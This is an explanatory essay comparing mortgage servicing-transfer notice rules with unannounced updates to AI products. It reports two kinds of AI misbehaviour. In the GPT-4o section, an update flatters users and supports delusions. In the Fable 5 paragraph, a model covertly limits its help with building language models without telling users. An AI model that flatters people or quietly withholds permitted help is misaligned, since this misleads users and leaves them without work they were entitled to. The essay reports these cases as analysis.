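The UCC's sponsors had already offered a narrower remedy. In 2002 they amended section 3-602 so that a payment to the previous holder of a note counts if the borrower has not yet received adequate notification of the transfer. Under the New Mexico Statutes' *Section 55-3-602* (2018), which follows the amended rule, the old or new holder must sign the notification, and it must identify the note and give an address for future payments. The borrower can ask for proof of the transfer, and payments to the previous holder still count until it arrives. This protection holds even against a buyer who took the note in good faith without knowing of the payment.

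Ten states had adopted the 2002 text of section 3-602 by November 2011, according to the Permanent Editorial Board for the Uniform Commercial Code. New Mexico's version took effect in January 2010, and the Minnesota Statutes (2007) already contained the amended section. Whitman also lists ten states, including Florida and Texas but not New Mexico, that had adopted a different 2002 amendment, about lost notes. Because adoption varies by state, a borrower has to look up their own state's version of section 3-602.

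Some states have their own rules. Under the Georgia Code's *§ 11-3-602*, a borrower who repays a negotiable note in installments may pay the old holder until the new one sends a registered or certified letter. Sending it to the borrower's last known address is enough, so the borrower bears the risk that it gets lost. The California Civil Code's *Section 2937* (2024) covers servicing transfers directly. A borrower whose payment was otherwise on time, and who made it before receiving written notice, owes no late charge and is not liable for paying the wrong company. The section sets no fixed limit, such as 60 days, on this protection.

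| Rule | Paying the old company is safe until | What the borrower is safe from |
|---|---|---|
| Federal 60-day payment protection | 60 days have passed since the transfer | Late fees and late reporting |
| UCC 9-406 (ordinary debts) | The debtor receives notification | Paying twice |
| UCC 3-602 as amended (negotiable notes) | The borrower receives adequate notification | Paying twice |
| Georgia (negotiable notes in installments) | The new holder sends a registered or certified letter | Paying twice |
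| Kansas (mortgages) | The new holder records the assignment | Paying twice |
| California (servicing transfers) | The borrower receives written notice | Late charges and paying twice |

Most of these rules are about a new owner of the debt. When only the servicing is transferred, the note may stay with the same owner, and the question is whether the old servicer was still the owner's agent when it took the payment. According to the official comments printed with the New Mexico Statutes, courts should apply the traditional rules of agency to such questions. A borrower who had not been told of the transfer could reasonably argue that the old servicer still appeared to be collecting for the owner, but may have to win that argument in court.

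California's rule avoids the argument and would protect the May payment in the example, but federal law may not leave it fully in force. The federal statute excuses a servicer from state notice requirements only if the servicer has followed the federal ones, so a company that sent no notice could hardly rely on that exemption. A company whose letter got lost has a better case, because it did what federal law required. But the California provision decides who bears the cost of a misdirected payment, not when and how to send a letter, so the exemption may not cover it.

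In a similar protection for AI users, the event that ends the protection would matter more than the number of days it lasts. If it lasts until the user receives notice, the company that made the change has a reason to make sure the notice arrives. The federal mortgage rule gives the new servicer no such reason, because the protection ends on the same day whether or not the borrower has received notice.

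### Writing to the servicer

A borrower who finds a late fee on the account can send the servicer what the statute calls a qualified written request. This letter identifies the borrower and the account, and either explains why the borrower thinks there is a mistake or says what information the borrower wants. A note on a payment coupon doesn't count.

The servicer has five business days to acknowledge the letter and 30 business days to correct the account or explain in writing why it thinks the account is right. It can take up to 15 more days if it explains the delay to the borrower before the 30 days are up. Congress set these limits in 2010, but at least one online copy of the U.S. Code still shows the earlier limits of 20 and 60 days in the main text and lists the change in the notes at the end.

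Suppose the borrower in the example discovers the problem in mid-May and the new servicer receives the letter on Monday 17 May. The servicer must acknowledge the letter by 24 May and answer it in full by around the end of June. It may not charge a fee for answering a valid request.

The letter also starts a second period of protection. For 60 days after receiving a request about disputed payments, the servicer may not report an overdue payment connected with the dispute to a credit bureau. In the example, this period lasts until 15 July. Because it starts when the servicer receives the request, it can still help a borrower who learned of the transfer after the first 60-day period ended. But it covers only credit reports, and a borrower must already know that something is wrong to use it.

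Borrowers have another reason to write early. A servicer can avoid liability if, within 60 days of discovering its own mistake, it tells the borrower and adjusts the account so that the borrower pays nothing extra. It loses that option once it receives the borrower's written notice of the error or the borrower sues.

### What a court can award

A borrower who sues under section 2605(f) can recover actual damages that resulted from the violation. If the servicer has a pattern or practice of breaking the rules, the court may award up to $2,000 more. A borrower who wins also recovers the costs of the case and reasonable attorney's fees.

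In a class action, the court may award each member up to $2,000 on top of actual damages, but these additional awards can't total more than $1 million or 1% of the servicer's net worth, whichever is less. If a servicer failed to notify 5,000 borrowers, the $1 million cap would allow an average of $200 each. If the servicer were worth $50 million, the 1% cap would reduce that to $100. Actual damages have no such limit, though each borrower's may be small.

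In the example, the May late fee would be the obvious actual damage. What a borrower can recover is less clear if the notice never came but nobody can identify a particular charge that resulted.

### Murray v. Newrez

A federal court in Brooklyn faced that question in April 2025. Sherry Ann Murray took out a $440,325 mortgage in 2005 and fell behind in 2009. The foreclosure case that followed ended in 2011, when Murray and the servicer at the time, GMAC Mortgage, modified the loan. By then the balance was $510,602.15. The agreement made $378,884.48 of it the new principal and deferred the rest, without interest, until 2035. Murray argued that the $70,277.15 increase over the original loan included fees that nobody had properly explained.

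According to the complaint, PHH Mortgage became the servicer or subservicer in 2018 and Newrez became the master servicer in April 2019, and Murray received no notice of any transfer. Murray's lawyers wrote to both companies in May 2024, and again in June, for information about the account. Neither company answered, and Murray sued in September.

In *Murray v. Newrez LLC*, Judge Allyne Ross had to take these allegations as true at that stage, and on that basis agreed that the companies had broken the law by ignoring the letters. The companies argued that Murray's requests were too broad to deserve an answer, but Ross pointed out that a servicer must explain even a refusal in writing. Ross also found that Murray had described enough financial injury to sue in federal court.

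Ross nevertheless dismissed the claim about the unanswered letters because Murray had not shown what harm the silence caused. The disputed fees dated from the 2011 modification, almost thirteen years before the letters. The cost of bringing the lawsuit did not count as actual damages, and Murray attributed the emotional distress to the modification too.

The claim about the missing transfer notices failed for the same reason. Murray said that without the notices it had been impossible to check the account or correct errors, and that improper fees had kept building up. But the complaint did not identify any fee or error that resulted from the transfer. Ross required specific facts connecting the missing notices to a loss, and dismissed the claim without prejudice, so Murray could try again with better allegations. After dismissing the federal claims, Ross also declined to hear the ones under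 New York law.

Murray might have sued too late in any case. Borrowers have three years to sue over a breach of the notice rules, and Murray sued more than five years after the 2019 transfer. Ross noted this but did not decide whether the suit was late. The time limit is awkward for this kind of violation because, without the letter, a borrower may not know there is anything to sue over.

Murray did not claim to have sent a payment to the wrong company, so the decision does not show that the borrower in the example would lose. Ross cited *Sutton v. CitiMortgage* (2017), in which another court gave an unwarranted service charge as a typical example of damages under this part of the law. A late fee on the May payment would seem to qualify. The borrower would still need to show that the notice would have prevented the mistake, which is easier for someone who had always paid on time than for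 someone already behind.

The damages requirement sensibly limits lawsuits. The court in *Sutton* feared that if incidental costs were enough, almost every unsatisfactory answer from a servicer could lead to one. But the requirement also means that a servicer can skip the notice and owe nothing to most of the borrowers it failed to notify, either because their payments arrived anyway or because they can't show how the missing notice harmed them. An AI user whose results got worse after an unannounced change would find it harder to prove that the lack of notice caused harm, because there would be no late fee on a statement to serve as evidence.

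#### Can a borrower get the $2,000 without other damages?

Ross held that a borrower must have some actual damages to recover the statute's "additional damages". The judge relied on the word "additional", as several other courts in New York had. Ross acknowledged that other courts lean the other way, and gave *Gorbaty v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2012) as an example. In that case, Judge Garaufis thought the word might well rule out such an award. He only assumed for the sake of argument that it didn't, because the borrower had not shown a pattern or practice anyway.

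The pattern requirement is probably the greater obstacle. *Gorbaty* defines a pattern or practice as a "standard or routine way of operating", and courts in New York have found that two or even three violations are not enough. One borrower's loan may not produce many more. Murray counted five violations by each company, but Ross reduced them to at most three: one missing transfer notice and two unanswered letters. Murray also pointed to other lawsuits and settlements involving the companies, but Ross considered these too general to show a pattern.

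The duty to forward or return a misdirected payment is in Regulation X but not in the statute, which raises the separate question of whether borrowers can sue over breaches of the regulation. Ross assumed that they can, partly because the CFPB has said so and partly because the statute forbids servicers to ignore the bureau's consumer protection rules. Because Ross did not rule on the point, a servicer that kept a borrower's payment could still contest it.

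### Enforcement and the missing error rate

A public agency can act when a borrower would have trouble suing. If an examiner finds that a servicer sent no letters after a large transfer, the agency doesn't have to wait for a borrower who can prove a loss. But the CFPB has cut back enforcement, which leaves more of this work to the states and private lawsuits.

It is hard to establish how often transfers lead to misdirected or wrongly recorded payments. GAO could not do so in 1989, and lawsuits are a poor measure. One online edition of the U.S. Code lists 618 court decisions that apply section 2605, but the section also covers written requests and escrow accounts, and the edition has fewer decisions from recent years. The figure also leaves out borrowers who pay an undeserved late fee and don't sue.

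## What AI providers have changed after sale, and what they told users

No one has a reliable count of silent updates to AI products, or of misdirected mortgage payments. A few silent updates became public, usually because users complained and the provider investigated. The provider's own account is generally the best evidence of what changed and when, because outsiders can't see its systems. It is weaker evidence of why the provider made the change, since it has a reputation to protect.

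| Change | In effect | What the provider told users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users | 24–29 April 2025 | No advance announcement; explanations on 29 April and 2 May |
| Faults in the systems that run Claude | August to early September 2025 | Dated notices from 9 September; full account on 17 September |
| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March–7 April 2026 | Pop-up and changelog entry; full account on 23 April |
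| Bug that discarded Claude Code's earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April 2026 | Full account on 23 April |
| Instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short | 16–20 April 2026 | Full account on 23 April |
| Lower hidden reasoning setting in GPT-5.6 Sol (reported) | Part of July 2026 | Reportedly an explanation after complaints |
| New GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT | From 6 August 2026 | Announcement and safety report on the same day |

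### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used by default, but kept the model's name. Users soon found that the new version praised almost any idea they put to it, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes favor answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

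OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It published its first explanation on 29 April, and the software developer Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May.

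In that account OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected users to find it "fairly subtle", and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. A rule requiring notice of important changes would have depended on OpenAI's own judgment of what was important, which was wrong in this case. A mortgage servicer deciding whether to send a letter only has to check facts, such as whether the payment address has changed.

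### Faults in Claude, August and September 2025

A few months later, users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse and less consistent answers. This time the provider had not meant to change anything. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on the company's status page, gives the dates of two bugs:

- One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its effects grew from 29 August.
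- Another affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3.

The final account, on 17 September, described three faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour, and that commentators pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms.

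The notice that gave the earliest bug's dates came five weeks after the bug started. Anthropic couldn't have warned users in advance about a bug it hadn't found, but a dated notice after the event still lets app developers check the work the model did in that period. This notice was of limited use because it gave the models and the dates but didn't identify which requests had gone wrong.

The faults affected Anthropic's API as well as its chatbot, so developers who had pinned a snapshot could get worse answers even though the weights had not changed.

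Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. The company denied this on its status page and again in its final account, which Willison (2025) quotes. The dates and the affected models fit its explanation, but outsiders could not check the denial directly.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, reads, writes and runs code largely on its own, and has a setting for reasoning effort. When Anthropic added the model Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it set the default effort to high. Some users then waited so long for answers that the screen seemed frozen, and the extra reasoning used up their allowances. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its own tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks.

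These details come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April. By then the company was also in a dispute about whether it had told users about the lower default. Anthropic had explained the change in a dialog box inside the product, and a spokesperson pointed out that the changelog listed it. But *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described the change as quiet and reported that many users thought the company had not drawn attention to it.

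If the changelog entry gave a version and a date, this was not a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense. Later events suggest that more publicity would not have solved the problem. After complaints began, Anthropic added notices at startup and made the effort setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. Some may have been happy with it, but enough of them objected that Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. For those who objected, the choice of default mattered more than the notice. According to Nolan, people on the Pro plan who used Claude through the desktop program or Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not change the default.

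Two other problems overlapped with this one. On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions left idle for more than an hour. The tool was supposed to delete its old reasoning once, to make resuming faster and cheaper, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later step. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the same bug made some users' allowances run out faster than expected. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

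On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. In one of a broader set of tests run later, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, by 3%. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Each problem affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Not all of its staff used the public version of the tool, and two unrelated experiments made the memory bug hard to reproduce. Human and automated reviews had also missed the bug. A notice rule can't make a company disclose a problem it hasn't found, but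 it could require the company to publish the problem's dates once it has.

On 23 April, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers. Unlike a borrower suing a servicer, subscribers didn't have to prove a loss to get something back. But a reset helps heavy users most and does little for someone who spent a day correcting bad code.

This time, the three problems did not affect developers who called the model directly through the API, but they did affect those who had built on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's ready-made kit for agents.

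### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public in July 2026. That month it reportedly lowered a hidden reasoning setting in Sol, the most capable of the models, temporarily from 960 to 128, and explained the change only after users complained.

The evidence for this case is thinner than for the others, and both numbers come from unofficial reports. In June, before the release, Digital Today relayed a leaker's claim that a setting some testers call the "juice value" had gone up from 768 to 960 in the coming model. OpenAI had not confirmed the claim. The figures also don't measure how much worse the answers got. 128 is about 13% of 960, but the scale may not be proportional to the computation the model uses, and many requests need little reasoning at any setting.

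OpenAI was more open about changes that subscribers would welcome. IT之家's *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol并放宽使用限额* (2026), a Chinese news report of 13 July, says traffic had reached about twice its previous peak. OpenAI responded by resetting usage allowances and temporarily lifting paying subscribers' five-hour limit. It also made Sol more efficient, which an employee expected to give subscribers about 10% more usage. The report does not mention a lower reasoning setting. eWeek's *OpenAI Temporarily Expands GPT-5.6 Sol Access for Paid Users* (2026) covers the same announcements. If the reported cut in reasoning is accurate, subscribers learned of it only later, although OpenAI had told them promptly about the extra usage.

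OpenAI had handled an earlier change of this kind differently. When it let ChatGPT users control how long GPT-5 reasoned, it introduced a new default called Standard. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a new ‘thinking’ control* reports that the old default for Plus subscribers remained available as Extended. Anyone who preferred the old behavior could find it by name and switch back.

### The August 2026 update

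On 6 August 2026, OpenAI changed the models in ChatGPT again, and this time it told users. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an updated Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers, with a slider for reasoning effort, and a smaller model, Luna, as the new default on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI also said that the version of Sol in Codex, its coding tool, and in ChatGPT's Work mode was not changing.

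OpenAI published a system card on the same day, which is a report on how a model performed in tests, mainly of safety. The card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), labels the two versions of Sol July and August to avoid confusion. The gains it reports include a score of 54.0 on a test of medical answers for clinicians, up from 38.4 for the older GPT-5.5 Instant. However, Sol did worse than the latest version of GPT-5.5 Instant at avoiding gore and forbidden sexual content, and in simulated conversations about self-harm.

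The self-harm results are interesting because OpenAI gives them for three successive versions of GPT-5.5 Instant as well. The scores show the share of the model's messages that complied with policy:

| Version | Score on simulated self-harm conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% |

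OpenAI made these conversations deliberately difficult, so the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT gives a bad answer in ordinary use. In a trial with real users, OpenAI found no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. But on this test, the model's behavior changed more with the June update, which kept the old name, than with the August replacement, which had a new one. A rule that required notice only when a model's name changes would not have covered the June update.

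The August disclosure had weaknesses too. The announcement described the improvements but only linked to the card for the safety results, so subscribers who didn't follow the link would not have learned about the losses. Plus and Pro subscribers got the new model the day OpenAI announced it, so they had no time to prepare. People could still disagree about whether the change was good for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* complained that free users no longer had access to OpenAI's best reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than the model those users had before. Both points were correct, and readers could weigh them because OpenAI had said which model was replacing which.

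OpenAI also dates some changes to its safety reports. The original *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, has a section on further security tests marked as added on 3 August. The card warns that the scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in earlier reports, so a published safety score can go out of date while the model's name stays the same.

However, publishing a document does not always inform the people it affects. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would limit its help with building advanced language models without telling the user. The limits were present at release, so they were not an update, but a researcher who got a poor answer could not know whether the limits were the cause. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported accusations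 of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized in a statement to *WIRED*, quoted by Willison (2026), and said it would make the limits visible.

### Confirmed changes and suspected ones

People who complain that an AI product has become worse usually claim that its answers are worse, that the provider changed something, and that it did so to save money. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

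OpenAI confirmed the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic confirmed the faults of 2025 and the three problems in Claude Code. In each case the company gave dates and a cause. The July 2026 change to GPT-5.6 Sol has been reported, but its details are uncertain. Many other complaints are still only users' impressions.

In 2025, users complained that Codex was getting steadily worse, and OpenAI's Codex team investigated. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found no single large problem that would explain a consistent decline, but had found smaller faults and shifts in behavior over time. New features had encouraged some of those shifts. One such feature, compaction, condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The users had noticed real changes, but probably not the steady decline they suspected.

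*Codex is rapidly degrading*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, shows how such complaints can mix different problems. Some participants describe a tool that hangs or gets stuck on simple tasks, and one asks whether there is an outage. Another remembers it being much better before its general release. A new model could cause any of this, but so could an overloaded server or a fault in the user's code editor. People also expect more of a tool as they give it harder work.

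Careful measurement by a user is better evidence, but the user can still infer the wrong cause. Nolan attributes a widely shared analysis of Claude Code to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She found that Claude had stopped reading several files before making a change and begun to edit almost at once, and that it made more mistakes and needed more correction. She linked this to shallower reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had only stopped displaying the full reasoning.

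Anthropic later confirmed that it lowered default effort on 4 March, which partly supports Laurenzo. But the decline found in the analysis began in late February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic confirmed. Something else may have contributed, or the early decline may have been ordinary variation. Nolan also reported a complaint from Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who found Claude Code sloppy even at maximum effort. The lower default can't explain that, though the memory bug might. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", which is right for the complaints as a whole but not necessarily for each one.

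The claim about money is harder to resolve. Nolan describes widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing capacity, which recent outages and tighter limits at peak hours made more plausible. Anthropic denied reducing quality to cope with demand and said it had acted on feedback about speed and usage. Lowering reasoning effort saves the provider computation whatever the motive, so the change fits either explanation. A protection for users would be easier to apply if it didn't depend on motive, just as the mortgage rule applies regardless of why the servicing was sold.

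These cases are not a fair sample of the changes providers make. They include changes that many people noticed and a company was willing to explain. An update that slightly worsened answers in one language, or on one rare task, might never attract enough complaints to start an investigation. Improvements attract few complaints. The cases show that providers can make important changes without adequate notice, but they don't show how often this happens.

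### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how much providers disclose about changes, whether or not a particular change caused trouble. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21, with 29 questions about each. The questions include whether a customer can pin a version, whether a changelog exists, how much notice the provider gives before retiring a model, and whether its safety reports identify the exact version tested.

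One person scored the answers from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, a date and a quotation for each. Archived copies from up to a year earlier helped fill gaps where documents had changed or were incomplete. When no provider met a criterion, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere had 22 points but a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI, because it had no comparable chatbot and two questions did not apply to it.

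The total is a rough guide because it mixes different things. A yes-or-no question is worth one point, while a question with a numerical answer, such as the number of days' notice before a model is retired, can be worth three. A provider can therefore gain more from a long retirement period than from publishing which snapshot each alias points to, which only two of the nine did. The individual answers reveal more:

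- Eight of the nine had public release notes, which covered new models and prices more reliably than changes to existing models.
- Two explicitly flagged changes relevant to safety in those notes.
- Of the seven with both a chatbot and an API, only Mistral included chatbot updates in its changelog for developers.
- Seven published numerical safety results.
- None gave outsiders a way to match the model they were using to the safety evaluation that described it.

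The last result is the most serious, and GPT-5 is an example. OpenAI published a detailed safety report on models it called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while developers could request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report did not specify which snapshot OpenAI had tested, so developers couldn't tell whether the results applied to the model they were using.

Anthropic came closest to showing customers that the model they use is the one it tested. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic identifies the released snapshot as the one it tested, although some of the figures on dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions. Customers still have to trust that the model answering under that name is the same snapshot, with the same filters and system prompt.

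Replicate, one of the seven hosting companies in the study, avoids part of the problem by labeling each version with a code computed from its contents and keeping old versions available. An evaluator who notes the code can later check that the hosted version is identical to the one tested. Contracts can also hinder independent checks. Six of the nine providers had terms that banned benchmarking (systematic testing of the model) or restricted competitors in ways that might cover it. Cohere, which had one of the best disclosure scores, explicitly banned benchmarking.

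The Scorecard relied on one rater. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores and whether similar evidence got similar treatment, but did not score the providers separately, so it is unknown how far a second rater would have agreed. Meta's API was open only to some customers for part of the study, which limited what the rater could verify. The answers describe one period in 2026, and providers may have changed their practices since.

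A low score shows only that an outsider would have had trouble finding out about silent updates, not that the provider made any. A provider with poor documentation might rarely change its models, while OpenAI, which scored highest, released the GPT-4o update.

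## Whether a change of payee is a fair comparison for a change of model

When a mortgage servicer takes over a loan, it knows where the next payment should go. The borrower doesn't know until someone writes. The argument for carrying the mortgage rule over to AI products starts from that imbalance and has four premises:

1. One party can make a change alone.
2. The other party can't see the change.
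3. The other party goes on relying on the old state of affairs.
4. The party that made the change can give notice cheaply.

The party that made the change should therefore give notice, and until it does, the other party should not bear the loss from relying on the old arrangement. Mortgage law uses letters to give notice and the 60-day payment protection to guard against the loss. Some state debt rules go further and protect the payer until notification arrives.

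No published work appears to compare servicing transfers with model updates, so this is an argument by analogy, not established legal doctrine. People who write about unannounced model changes have used other precedents. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) draws on software security, where a warning about a flaw names the exact versions affected. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, by the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, cites aircraft, bridges and medical devices, which engineers must retest after a significant change.

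*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that US government agencies give notice when they materially change an AI system they use, and explain the expected effect. It compares this to the "logical outgrowth" test, which requires an agency's final rule to follow reasonably from the draft on which the public commented. Credit-card law is another possible precedent, for changes in price. The software, engineering and agency precedents deal with identifying, testing or explaining a change. The mortgage rule also covers who pays when someone relied on the old version.

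### How well the premises fit

AI providers can make changes unilaterally. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, examined the terms and public documentation of five providers and one hosting company. No contract promised a stable model or an announcement of changes, and every contract reserved a right to change or discontinue the service. Facchini was the only person who classified the passages, with help from a language model, so another reader might have sorted some of them differently.

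Facchini also tested how much of a model change a user can see. The models had to decide whether to invest in a startup, and the founders differed only in name and university. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 favored founders from elite universities. A year later, the model under the same dated name still favored them, but by about a fifth less, and its overall pattern of bias had changed. Nothing in the model's responses indicated the change, and OpenAI's documents don't explain it.

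Reliance varies much more among AI users than among borrowers. Everyone with a mortgage has to send a payment somewhere each month. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hardly relies on how it behaved last week, but an app developer who spent a month testing prompts relies on that behavior, as does an investment fund that paid for a bias audit. The third premise is therefore true of the developer and the fund but mostly false of the person who wants a recipe.

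Telling people about a change takes little effort. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for 25 August 2026 even specify that free users can have three active scheduled tasks. Together AI publishes its models' precision, so Abraham and Bucknall infer that other hosts' omission of it is "a documentation choice rather than a technical limitation".

Finding out what a model change does is harder than reporting that it happened. A servicer knows exactly how a transfer affects the next payment, whereas OpenAI knew it was replacing GPT-4o in April 2025 and still misjudged the result. The fourth premise therefore supports a notice that something changed on a certain date, but gives less support to a duty to predict the consequences.

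The argument also needs the unstated premise that the person can do something useful with the notice. A borrower can redirect the payment, and a developer can rerun tests or pin a snapshot, but a chatbot subscriber who can't choose a version can only check the answers more carefully or cancel.

### Assignment and modification

An assignment transfers one party's rights under a contract to someone else, usually without the other side's consent. The law allows this because the other side's duty stays about the same. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2016) gives the example of a newspaper subscriber who moves away and assigns the subscription to someone on the same delivery route. A change in who receives a payment doesn't count as a material change of duty either.

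The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-210*, a rule for sales of goods, normally bars a party from assigning a right if that would materially change the other side's duty, increase its burden or risk, or reduce its chance of getting what it was promised.

At least on paper, a servicing transfer changes only the payee. The sample letter in the CFPB's *Appendix MS-2 to Part 1024* includes the sentence "Nothing else about your mortgage loan will change," which no AI provider could honestly write about a new model.

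A model update is closer to what contract law calls a modification, which normally needs both sides' agreement. It is hard to say what counts as agreement when a company has many customers and most never reply. The Arizona Supreme Court considered that problem in *Cornell v. Desert Financial Credit Union* (2023). Eva Cornell's agreement with her credit union let it change the terms. In 2021 it added a clause that sent disputes to arbitration, a private process that replaces a lawsuit, and announced the change in an orange-and-blue banner on its monthly statements. Customers could opt out by 30 April and keep their accounts. Cornell saw the banner twice, never clicked on it, and sued over overdraft fees in May.

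A federal court asked the Arizona court whether silence can amount to acceptance. Justice Lopez answered that it can, under these conditions:

- The original terms warned customers that the company might change them.
- The customer received reasonable notice and a chance to refuse while keeping the existing arrangement.
- The customer carried on after a reasonable deadline for refusing.

The customer need not have read the notice. The court adopted this approach from a draft of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, whose members are judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the draft, a company may drop a customer who refuses, but only if it reserved that power at the start and the customer would not suffer an unreasonable cost, loss of value or personal burden.

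If this standard applied to model updates, the provider would have to announce the new model and also let users stay on the old one, which is more than the mortgage rule requires. OpenAI did something similar when it kept ChatGPT's earlier reasoning default available under the name Extended. Meeting the standard would also cost the provider more than it cost the credit union. Keeping an old arbitration policy in force for a few customers costs almost nothing, but an old model takes up computing capacity for as long as anyone uses it.

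Providers can reasonably reply that if the contract never promised a particular model and reserved the right to change the service, replacing the model performs the contract rather than modifying it. The Restatement may leave room for that reply, since The ALI Adviser's *Consumer Contracts* lists "discretionary obligations" in a separate section from modifications. *Cornell* also concerned a legal term, not the quality of a service. It usefully illustrates what fair consent could look like, but it is weak support for a legal right to the old model.

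A change of payee is more like a change of model when the new payee is a servicer, because a servicer takes over duties as well as rights. Contract law restricts the transfer of duties, called delegation, more than the transfer of rights. Under the Massachusetts sales rule, the party that delegates remains liable, and the other side can demand assurances from the party taking over the duties.

When a transfer loses a troubled borrower's files, as often happened in the 2008 crisis, it changes what the borrower receives, much as a model update changes what a user receives. But the 60-day protection covers only the payment, so the mortgage rule helps least with the kind of change that most resembles a model update.

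### Where notice is not enough

Whether a payment reached the old servicer on time has a yes-or-no answer, but whether a model got worse can depend on what one measures. The successor to one DeepSeek model was more biased by one measure and less biased by another. Facchini compared the two models and found that the gap between how often they funded elite founders and other founders grew from about 7 to 34 percentage points. When the models did invest, the gap in the amount shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000.

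A notice can avoid this problem by giving the version and date without calling the new model better or worse, but an automatic protection can't avoid it so easily. Congress could forbid a late fee on any payment received by a certain day because the day is easy to establish. There is no equally simple test for a bad answer, and a model can give bad answers with or without an update.

The two cases also differ in who imposes the loss. Servicers usually keep late fees, so the law can protect borrowers by barring the servicer from charging those fees. An AI user's loss often comes from someone who had nothing to do with the update and whose decision the provider can't reverse. A client may refuse to pay for a faulty report, an employer may discipline the person who wrote it, or a court may penalize a lawyer for an error in a filing.

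Employers in New York City face a version of this problem. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required an independent bias audit of their AI hiring tools, and the result can serve as evidence for up to a year. If the provider changes the model in the second month, the employer is still responsible for the tool, but the audit describes a model no longer in use. Facchini argues that accountability normally assumes that whoever must explain a system also controls it, but here the provider controls the model.

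Notice would let the employer order another audit but wouldn't cover its cost. The employer would also need compensation from the provider, or at least a dated record to show the city. Providers could fairly object to unlimited liability, since a cheap subscription may contribute to a very expensive contract and they can't know which ones do.

Notice can even leave people worse off if it is all they get. In *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, McCoy (2025), a law professor who advised on the project, describes how the Restatement's drafters struggled with this. One had co-written a book on the failure of mandatory disclosure, and another had shown that almost nobody reads online contract terms. The final text still generally lets fine print bind consumers who had proper notice, subject to defenses that are often hard to prove. McCoy also warns that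 the law's emphasis on notice encourages companies to use conspicuous print to defend against claims of unfairness.

A provider could use a changelog the same way, pointing to the entry and leaving the loss with the user who missed it. The mortgage rule prevents servicers from doing this for 60 days, because the protection applies whether or not the borrower read the letters.

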